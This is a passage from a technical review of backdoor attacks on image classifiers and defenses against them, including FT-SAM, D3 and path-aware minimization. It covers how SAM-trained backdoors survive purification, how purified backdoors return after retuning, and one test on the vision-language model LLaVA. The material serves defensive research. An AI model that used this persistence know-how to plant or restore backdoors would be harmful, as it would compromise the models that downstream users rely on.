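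SAM also increased the weight norms of the neurons with the highest TAC in the last convolutional layer, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM shrinks them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since their model trains on poisoned images and FT-SAM uses only clean ones. Because TAC grows in proportion to a neuron's weights, the higher TAC may partly reflect the larger norms. The detection rates are better evidence that the backdoor became more distinct, but they don't measure whether it became harder to remove.

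### FT-SAM against a SAM-trained backdoor

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* provides that test. Its attack trains the backdoored model with SAM, then prepares it in a second stage for later fine-tuning on clean images. To separate the effects of the two stages, Pham and colleagues trained four versions of a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. Before any defense, the trigger worked on more than 99.6% of images in all four versions. The table gives the ASR after each defense, including the teacher-based NAD.

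| How the attacker trained the model | FT, rate 0.005 | FT, rate 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.08 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| SAM only | 28.60 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| Second stage only | 96.31 | 40.52 | 80.00 | 6.13 |
| SAM and second stage | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When only the attacker's optimizer changed, FT-SAM went from removing the backdoor almost completely to leaving it untouched, but plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate still removed it. The second stage defeated plain fine-tuning but not FT-SAM, so an attacker needs both the optimizer change and the second stage to defeat all the defenses in the table.

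The backdoor's strength alone can't explain the 99.99%, because a stronger backdoor should also have survived plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. A more likely explanation is that the attacker's SAM training had already done the optimization that FT-SAM performs. Pham and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 for both attack and defense. SAM training ends at weights where the gradients at the perturbed points roughly cancel out over the training data, and FT-SAM builds its updates from those same gradients. Plain fine-tuning uses the gradient at the unperturbed weights, which SAM training need not bring to zero.

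The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005 lowered the SAM-trained model's accuracy from 90.20% to 87.59%, so it must have changed the model considerably. After FT-SAM at the same rate, accuracy was 90.49%. Comparing how far each method moved the weights would test the explanation directly.

This was also the same mild version of FT-SAM that had worked poorly against the ordinary blended backdoor. Pham and colleagues tested it with only this radius and one learning rate. The 99.99% is a single result, for one attack on a small network. They write that SAM makes ordinary backdoors more durable only in some cases.

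The results for the full method cover more cases. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with ResNet18, the ASR after FT-SAM never fell below 97.9% for any of four attacks. With the second stage but no SAM, FT-SAM reduced the ASR of the BadNets backdoor to between 2.8% and 13.6% on CIFAR-10, depending on the variant, and to below 2% on GTSRB in all but one variant, where it was 16.5%. The full method only partly resisted FT-SAM on ImageNet-10, where the ASR afterward was between 36% and 88%.

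### Curvature of the backdoor loss

A backdoor survives a movement of the weights if the backdoor loss, meaning the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels, stays low. Near a minimum, the same Hessian approximation applies to this loss as to any other. If the curvature in the direction of movement is 100, moving a distance of 0.2 raises the loss by 2, which cuts the probability of the attacker's class from nearly 100% to about 14%. If the curvature is 1, the same movement raises the loss by only 0.02, and the defender has to move the weights ten times as far to raise it by 2.

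Pham and colleagues use this approximation to explain why their backdoors persist. They assume that SAM brings the largest eigenvalue close to zero, but they report no Hessian measurements. They do find that gradients start out much smaller during plain fine-tuning for their models than for ordinary backdoored ones, so a flat model also tends to move less. But they made that comparison with their full method, whose second stage trains on clean images and would shrink the gradients by itself.

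Training with SAM on poisoned data favors weights where the loss is flat on the whole mixture, which is mostly clean images, while a defender can measure flatness only on a clean sample. The resulting model's loss can be flat on both clean and triggered images, so low curvature on the defender's sample can't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

### A defense that ignores sharpness

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, start from the same approximation and conclude that the defender should move further from the original weights. They fine-tuned four backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 models and evaluated points along the straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones to a point twice as far away. For WaNet, input-aware and SSBA, the backdoor loss stayed low up to the fine-tuned weights. Beyond those weights, it rose substantially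 and the ASR fell, with little effect on the clean loss.

Their defense, D3, is the one in which Song and colleagues found severe damage to individual classes. It minimizes

−d(θₛ, θₛ⁰) + λ · max(0, L − ε)

Here d is the distance between the current and original weights of the network's linear layers, and L is the clean loss. With ε = 0.1, the penalty starts once the model's typical confidence in the right class drops below about 90%. D3 also constrains the norm of the linear weights, because scaling them all up would increase d without changing any prediction. The first term keeps moving the weights even when the clean loss gives no gradient, so D3 doesn't depend on the original minimum being sharp.

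Wei and colleagues then trained backdoors with SAM at three perturbation budgets and tested plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and D3 against them. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. The column for ordinary training comes from their main comparison.

| Attack | Defense | Ordinary training | SAM, budget 1 | SAM, budget 2 | SAM, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | FT | 1.48 | 26.30 | 33.01 | 71.24 |
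| BadNets | FT-SAM | 2.28 | 17.74 | 36.34 | 54.79 |
| BadNets | D3 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Blended | FT | 96.11 | 71.80 | 83.42 | 82.17 |
| Blended | FT-SAM | 11.61 | 72.71 | 82.80 | 91.93 |
| Blended | D3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 2.74 |
| WaNet | FT | 17.10 | 15.88 | 18.47 | 21.38 |
| WaNet | FT-SAM | 1.31 | 5.57 | 10.97 | 18.87 |
| WaNet | D3 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.48 |

FT-SAM got steadily worse against all three attacks as the attacker's budget grew. This is stronger evidence than Pham's single figure because it shows a trend and because the defense was probably at full strength. Wei and colleagues ran FT-SAM with BackdoorBench's recommended settings, and Zhu and colleagues used an adaptive radius of 2 for this network and image set. If Wei's budgets are on the same adaptive scale, as their size suggests, FT-SAM failed on the blended backdoor even when its radius was twice the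 attacker's.

The two groups got different results with plain fine-tuning. In Pham's test it removed a SAM-trained BadNets backdoor at a rate of 0.01, while in Wei's it left an ASR of 26% to 71%. Pham's clean images were new to the model, which may explain some of the gap, and the SAM budgets also differed. SAM training didn't protect every backdoor from every defense. Plain fine-tuning left less of the blended backdoor after SAM training than after ordinary training, although it failed to remove the backdoor in either case.

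D3 kept the ASR below 3% throughout, with accuracy 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than FT-SAM's. But the attacker in these tests sought only a flat region. An attacker who knew about D3 could train the model to keep its backdoor when the linear layers change, and Wei and colleagues didn't test that.

### A flatter backdoor in an image-text model

All of these networks are small image classifiers. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a larger model, CLIP, which matches images with captions. They used a curvature penalty instead of SAM. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the backdoor loss was 1.60 × 10⁵, compared with 3.27 × 10⁵ for their earlier attack, BadCLIP. The newer backdoor is therefore flatter, but both values are very large, so neither backdoor is flat in absolute terms.

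BadCLIP++ was also more persistent than BadCLIP. CleanerCLIP, a defense that fine-tunes on recombined clean data, cut the ASR of BadCLIP to 1.61% but left BadCLIP++ at 96.32%. The difference can't be credited to curvature alone, because Liang and colleagues also changed the trigger, the choice of poisoned examples and other parts of the training. They didn't test FT-SAM, but they did test the 2025 weight-symmetry defense of Peng and colleagues. It left BadCLIP++ with an ASR of 99.99% and an ordinary BadNets attack on CLIP with 93.89%, so flatness probably had little to do with its failure on BadCLIP++.

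### Models of unknown origin

An unsophisticated attacker could plant a backdoor in a SAM-trained model by controlling only the data. A developer who used SAM to improve accuracy and trained on scraped images, some of them poisoned, would produce the kind of model on which FT-SAM left the BadNets backdoor with a 99.99% attack success rate.

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know which optimizer produced it and can't tell from its clean accuracy. In Wei's tests, FT-SAM left the clean accuracy of the SAM-trained models between 91% and 93%, whether the trigger still worked on 6% or 92% of images. Adding plain fine-tuning at a high learning rate would have helped in Pham's experiment but failed in Wei's against the BadNets and blended attacks.

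A larger radius might restore some of FT-SAM's effect, since the attacker flattened the loss only out to a certain distance. Neither group varied the defender's radius while holding the attacker's fixed. Doing so on the same backdoored model, from well below the attacker's radius to well above it, would show whether a larger radius restores FT-SAM's effect and how much clean accuracy the model loses.

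## Tests of whether a removed backdoor comes back

A low ASR after purification can mean that the network has lost what it learned about the trigger, or that it kept most of it but other weights now counteract it. Retraining helps tell these cases apart, because a network that still holds most of a backdoor should need very few triggered images to relearn it.

### Retuning a purified model

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on five purification methods in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The methods were FT-SAM (listed in their tables as "SAM"), ANP, i-BAU, feature shift tuning (FST) and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

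Min and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) before purification, after it, and again after "retuning" the purified model for five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the retuning set held 1,000 images, of which 1 to 10, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They retuned two reference models in the same way: one that never had a backdoor, and one whose backdoor had been removed by exact purification (EP), which fine-tunes the model on images that carry the true trigger and their correct labels. EP isn't a practical defense because a real defender doesn't know the trigger.

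The table gives the ASR after purification and then after retuning, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning ratio. Before purification, all four backdoors had an ASR above 96%. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |
| EP | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
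| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
| ANP | 4.24 / 100 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 |
| i-BAU | 1.61 / 100 | 5.77 / 100 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 |
| FST | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 / 100 | 0.00 / 99.80 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |

FT-SAM's average attack success rate rose from 3.0% to 87.3% after retuning. Only ANP had a lower average, at 83.9%. The five methods differed much less from one another than from the two reference models.

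Min and colleagues ran FT-SAM with a radius of 1 for 20 epochs, while the original CIFAR-10 experiments used a radius of 2 for 100 epochs. A larger radius and more epochs might leave less of the backdoor in the model. They also did not test plain fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether SAM makes removal more durable than plain fine-tuning does.

The backdoors that FT-SAM removed did not always fully return after retuning. The CLA backdoor reached an ASR of 17.96% on ResNet-50 and 12.23% on DenseNet-161, and the blended backdoor reached 32.16% on ResNet-18 at a 10% poisoning ratio.

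The number of triggered images also affects how alarming the result is. Min and colleagues used only five BadNets images because ten would already have raised the clean network's ASR significantly. Those five images completely restored the backdoor in the FT-SAM model but did not implant it in the clean network, so part of the backdoor had clearly survived. However, an attacker may need only a handful fewer images to restore the backdoor than to plant a new one in a clean model.

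### Paths back to the backdoored model

To look for an explanation, Min and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) along the straight path from the backdoored model to each purified one. Pham and colleagues had studied such paths for ordinary backdoors.

For the five practical methods, the ASR was already above 20% when the purified model still made up close to half of the mixture. For EP, it was 2% or lower at that point, and the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the practical methods stop too early. The trigger no longer works at the weights these methods reach, but it works again a short way back along the path, so brief retuning can easily reactivate the backdoor.

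They also describe the backdoored and purified models as lying in separate basins of the loss surface, which is harder to accept. A barrier between two models normally means that some mixture does worse than both. They measured error on triggered images, counting any image not assigned to the attacker's class as an error. That error is near zero for the backdoored model and near 100% for the purified one, so it has to rise between them even without a barrier. On clean images, they found almost no barrier, as Pham and colleagues had for BadNets.

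The proportions also leave out the length of the path. Suppose one purified model lies 10 units from the backdoored model and responds to the trigger again halfway back, after 5 units. Another lies 5 units away and responds again only after 80% of the path, which is 4 units. The second model looks safer on the plot but needs to move a shorter distance before the backdoor returns. Reporting weight distances alongside the plots would show whether EP's models are further from the backdoor.

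### Path-aware minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, path-aware minimization (PAM), tries to push the model further down the path than ordinary purification does. With w₀ for the backdoored weights, w for the current weights and d = w₀ − w, the objective is

min over w of the average of L(w + ρ d/‖d‖)

The average runs over the clean images and a set of reconstructed triggered images with correct labels. The term ρ d/‖d‖ is a step of length ρ from the current weights toward the backdoored ones. The procedure is as follows:

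1. Run BTI-DBF on the backdoored model to reconstruct a likely trigger, and produce images that carry it.
2. Give those images their correct labels and add them to the clean sample.
3. Start from w = w₀.
4. Draw a batch and compute d.
5. Move the weights a distance ρ toward w₀.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the batch at that point.
7. Return to w and subtract η times that gradient.
8. Repeat from step 4 for the planned number of updates.

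At the first update, w equals w₀, so d is zero and has no direction. The algorithm as written doesn't address this case, but an ordinary gradient step would presumably work. While w is within ρ of w₀, the step in the formula goes past the backdoored model. The gradient comes from a true mixture of the two models only once w is more than ρ from w₀.

A one-weight example, which is not from the paper, shows why the gradient from that point helps. Suppose the model assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The backdoored model has w = 5, so this probability is 99.3%. Tuning on triggered images with correct labels lowers w, and the gradient equals the probability. At w = −3, the probability is 4.7%, so the gradient is only 0.047 and tuning has nearly stalled. PAM with ρ = 4 instead uses the gradient of 0.73 at w = 1.

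If both methods stop once the gradient falls to 0.05, ordinary tuning ends with w at about −2.9 and PAM with w at about −6.9. To restore the backdoor, an attacker has to bring w back above zero, which is more than twice as far after PAM.

### PAM's perturbation and SAM's

PAM's update has the same form as SAM's, but it displaces the weights in a different way.

| | FT-SAM | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the loss | clean | clean, plus reconstructed triggered images with correct labels |
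| Displacement | ρ T²g/‖Tg‖ | ρ d/‖d‖ |
| Direction | uphill on the current batch's loss | toward the backdoored weights |
| Limit on size | relative to each weight | total distance of exactly ρ |
| Change from batch to batch | a new direction for each batch | changes only as w moves |
| Gradients per update | two | one |
| What the defender needs | clean images | clean images, the original weights and a reconstructed trigger |

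In the one-weight example, w affects the output only on triggered images, so its gradient on clean images is zero and FT-SAM would neither perturb nor update it. FT-SAM can weaken a backdoor only through weights that also affect the output on clean images, whereas PAM acts on the trigger response directly through its reconstructed images.

The reconstructed images might therefore account for the whole effect, with the path adding nothing. Min and colleagues tested this by running SAM on the same images. After retuning, the average ASR over the four attacks was 96.5%, compared with 4.6% for PAM, so SAM's displacement could not replace PAM's. This SAM baseline looks weak, though, because it left the blended backdoor with an ASR of 42.49% before any retuning, while BTI-DBF alone had reduced that ASR to zero and FT-SAM alone to 2.01%.

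### PAM's results

The table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in percent.

| Setting (poisoning ratio) | ACC before | ACC after FT-SAM | ACC after PAM | Retuned ASR, FT-SAM | Retuned ASR, PAM | Retuned ASR, EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (5%) | 94.6 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (10%) | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 78.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
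| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (5%) | 94.1 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 57.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 (5%) | 89.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 56.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (5%) | 78.8 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 (5%) | 73.1 | 70.5 | 68.2 | 87.3 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

PAM comes close to EP on every dataset except Tiny ImageNet, where the attack success rate (ASR) of the SSBA backdoor rose back to 14.26%. Min and colleagues report that the average ASR after retuning is below 4.5% on all three datasets and that accuracy falls by around 2%. However, their own figures for Tiny ImageNet show an average ASR of 7.5% and an accuracy loss of nearly five points.

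For the blended attack on CIFAR-10, they also varied ρ:

| ρ | ACC after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The ASR right after purification is almost the same at ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, but the ASR after retuning differs by a factor of nearly four, so even a defender who could measure the ASR right after purification would miss the difference. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by keeping clean accuracy above a threshold such as 92%, a method that needs no triggered images. But in their main CIFAR-10 tests they used ρ = 0.5 for the blended and SSBA attacks and 0.9 for BadNets and CLA, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for.

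### A less favourable test of PAM

Zhu, Wei and colleagues, a different group from the one that introduced FT-SAM, ran PAM against ten attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They did not test FT-SAM. The last column gives results for their own version of exact purification, which uses the true trigger. Refool uses reflections as triggers, Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and the two "Adap" attacks leave some triggered training images with correct labels.

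| Attack | ASR after PAM | PAM, retuned | True trigger known, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00 | 58.10 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 0.40 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
| SSBA | 5.80 | 1.90 | 26.10 |
| Input-aware | 8.30 | 9.60 | 0.80 |
| WaNet | 20.30 | 19.40 | 0.10 |
| SIG | 4.04 | 69.62 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus | 0.00 | 72.66 | 2.60 |
| Refool | 6.70 | 82.50 | 70.80 |
| Adap-Blend | 54.70 | 72.50 | 0.00 |
| Adap-Patch | 28.40 | 45.60 | 0.00 |
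| Average | 12.86 | 45.18 | 10.04 |

PAM also lowered average accuracy from 90.32% to 83.14%. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to the reconstruction step, because BTI-DBF struggles when the trigger's features overlap with those of ordinary images, as in Refool, SIG and Narcissus. This overlap doesn't explain the BadNets result, where the ASR after retuning was 58.10% in this test but 3.90% in the test by Min and colleagues. Unstable reconstruction might explain it, since BTI-DBF leaves the blended backdoor with an ASR of 5.60% in one of the paper's tables and 82.60% in another. The Refool result is weak evidence about PAM, because that backdoor came back even after training with the true trigger.

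BI-BAU trains the network on adversarial images that push its features in the direction of the backdoor. After retuning, the average attack success rate was 12.48%, and accuracy was about six points below the backdoored model's.

The same experiments cast doubt on the backdoor existence coefficient, discussed earlier in connection with neurons. Across seven attacks, SAU had lower coefficients than ANP (0.04 to 0.18 versus 0.30 to 0.68, after rescaling), but its average ASR after retuning was higher, at about 80% versus about 44%. FT-SAM's relatively low coefficient is therefore poor evidence that the backdoors it removes would be slow to return.

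### Altered triggers

Retuning changes the model. Other researchers left the purified model alone and asked whether some altered version of the trigger still works on it. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that one usually does. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM had lowered the average ASR to 4.35%. With altered triggers it was 95.97% when the attacker could read the model's weights, and 75.10% when the attacker could only submit images and see the scores. The second figure was the highest among the six defenses they tested. (Their FT-SAM results for a third case, in which the attacker works from other purified models, match the i-BAU column of a different table for all seven attacks and look like a copying error.)

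Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can fool almost any ordinary network, backdoored or not. The relevant comparison is therefore with a network that never had a backdoor, which Zhu, Liang and Wu include. Their figures for purified models are averages over the attacks and defenses they used.

| Network and image set | Clean model, weights known | Purified models, weights known | Clean model, queries only | Purified models, queries only |
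|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, most of the high attack success rate (ASR) comes from a vulnerability that every such network has, and the remains of the backdoor add 3 to 9 points. On Tiny ImageNet, they add about 27 to 31 points. Adding random noise to each input did little as a defense. With FT-SAM, noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to 84.84% still left an ASR of 86.36%.

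Min and colleagues also tested altered inputs on CIFAR-10. These raised the ASR of the purified models by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean models. This is better evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the researchers excluded changes that would also fool a model without one. They present the attack as needing only queries, but preparing it relied on a retuned copy of the purified model, which an attacker restricted to queries would not have. Inputs prepared against one purification method had an average ASR of 32.1% when used on the others.

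Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, make the broadest claim, that training on a trigger inevitably makes the model vulnerable to many other triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the defense BAN reduced the original trigger's ASR to 9–21%, but alternative triggers still had an ASR of 74–87%. NAD reduced the original trigger's ASR to 8–10%, but alternative triggers still had an ASR of 63–85%. Even fine-tuning with the true trigger and correct labels, the equivalent of EP, often left alternative triggers working.

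Abad and colleagues don't report how often alternative triggers of this kind fool a clean model, and Zhu, Liang and Wu's results on clean CIFAR-10 models suggest that they could do so often. Abad and colleagues argue that their triggers use the backdoor itself, because they shift the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger. But their search rewards that shift, and they define the backdoor region as all the features that the classifier assigns to the target class, a region that a clean model also has. They did not test their triggers against FT-SAM.

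### What the attacker needs

Retuning requires changing the model's weights after purification, so an attacker can't do it if the defender keeps the weights private and never trains the classifier again. For that defender, the low ASR after FT-SAM fairly measures the risk from the original trigger. Altered-trigger attacks are still possible because they need only access to the inputs, but a clean model deployed the same way would face much of the same risk.

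The retuning results matter more when a purified model's owner keeps training it. For example, an organization might purify a downloaded model and then fine-tune it every month on images from its users. The retuning sets on CIFAR-10 contained 0.1 to 1% triggered images, and an attacker who knows the trigger could plausibly add that many. The results matter less for a purified model published for others to download. Someone could retune it to restore the backdoor and pass it on, but they could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model, so the next user has to distrust the download either way.

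*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the retuning test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Models defended with two pruning methods, fine-pruning and the channel-pruning method of Zheng and colleagues, regained a high ASR after fine-tuning on as few as 50 poisoned samples. The ASR rose more slowly with the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never backdoored, so it can't rule out that 50 samples are enough to plant the backdoor from scratch.
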